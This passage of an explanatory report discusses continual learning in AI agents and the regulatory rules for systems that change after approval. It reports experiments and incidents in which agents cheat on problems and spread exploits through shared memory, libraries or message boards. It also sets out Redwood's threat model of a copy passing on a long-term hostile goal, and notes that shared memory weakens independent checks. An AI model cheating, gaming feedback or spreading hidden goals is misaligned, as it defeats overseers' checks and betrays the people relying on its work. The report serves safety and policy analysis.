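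These experiments provide strong evidence that agents influence one another through what they read, but they don't show that the influence lasts. All the models had fixed weights, and on the networks' second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open what happens when an accepted cheat enters a long-term memory or a training set.

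Similar things have happened outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that proved theorems and shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a way to make unproven statements trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. In another incident, OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged an existing tendency.

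*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes a model that rarely adopts harmful goals, and only in situations that tests before release don't cover. A copy that adopted a long-term goal would have a reason to pass it on, for instance through shared code or memory. Redwood considers this unlikely with current models, which are poor at long-term planning and concealment, but thinks it is the most plausible way for consistently hostile behaviour to arise in the near future. Of five companies whose reports it reviewed, only Anthropic discussed this risk, in its report on Claude Mythos.

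Shared learning can also weaken the engineer's other checks. If the agents that replicate and criticize her agent's work read the same memory, they may pick up the same mistakes and become less independent of her agent. She can use copies without access to the shared memory as checkers, although they will also lack any true findings stored there.

### The case for continued learning

Freezing a system doesn't keep it safe or useful indefinitely, because the world around it changes. A robot's joints wear out, programmers adopt new libraries, and each assignment a ride-hailing service makes changes where its drivers are. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems should go on learning wherever they receive reliable feedback in use. Lyft's matching system, which learns from completed rides, earned the company more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. An updated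 version of Cursor's code-completion tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Continued learning can also help with safety. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that developers could correct a bad habit soon after it appears, instead of waiting for the next major version. Memories in plain language would give monitors more to read. An agent that remembers its earlier work could report on it more fully. For example, if the engineer's agent remembered its nine discarded runs, it could mention them when she asked.

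The figures from Lyft and Cursor measure business success, not safety. The argument also depends on feedback that developers can trust, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. Composer's broken tool calls show how easily a system can learn to exploit feedback that seems reliable.

Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, but would prefer the system to decide for itself when and how to update. The decision to update gives an overseer a good opportunity to test the new version. Cursor learns from users several times a day but still tests each version and releases it separately, which suggests a compromise. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that developers can switch to if the learning system behaves unexpectedly.

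### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators have to decide which changes require a new approval. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. If the system goes on learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

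These rules suit systems whose changes are predictable, such as a scanner that gets better at detecting one disease. Nobody can describe in advance what a research agent will discover, but its developer could still specify the tests every update must pass and the point at which learning must stop.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that other rules, in parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That threshold is a weaker guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect monitoring after release to become more important for this reason, and note that the EU's code of practice already requires some.

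Continued learning also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully trains a model not to discriminate, and a software company that adapts it for insurers. Over months of use, an insurance agent unintentionally teaches the model to treat customers unfairly. The agent caused the change but probably had no way to detect it. The developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. A detailed log of updates would at least help a court establish when the behaviour began and what the system was learning from at the time.
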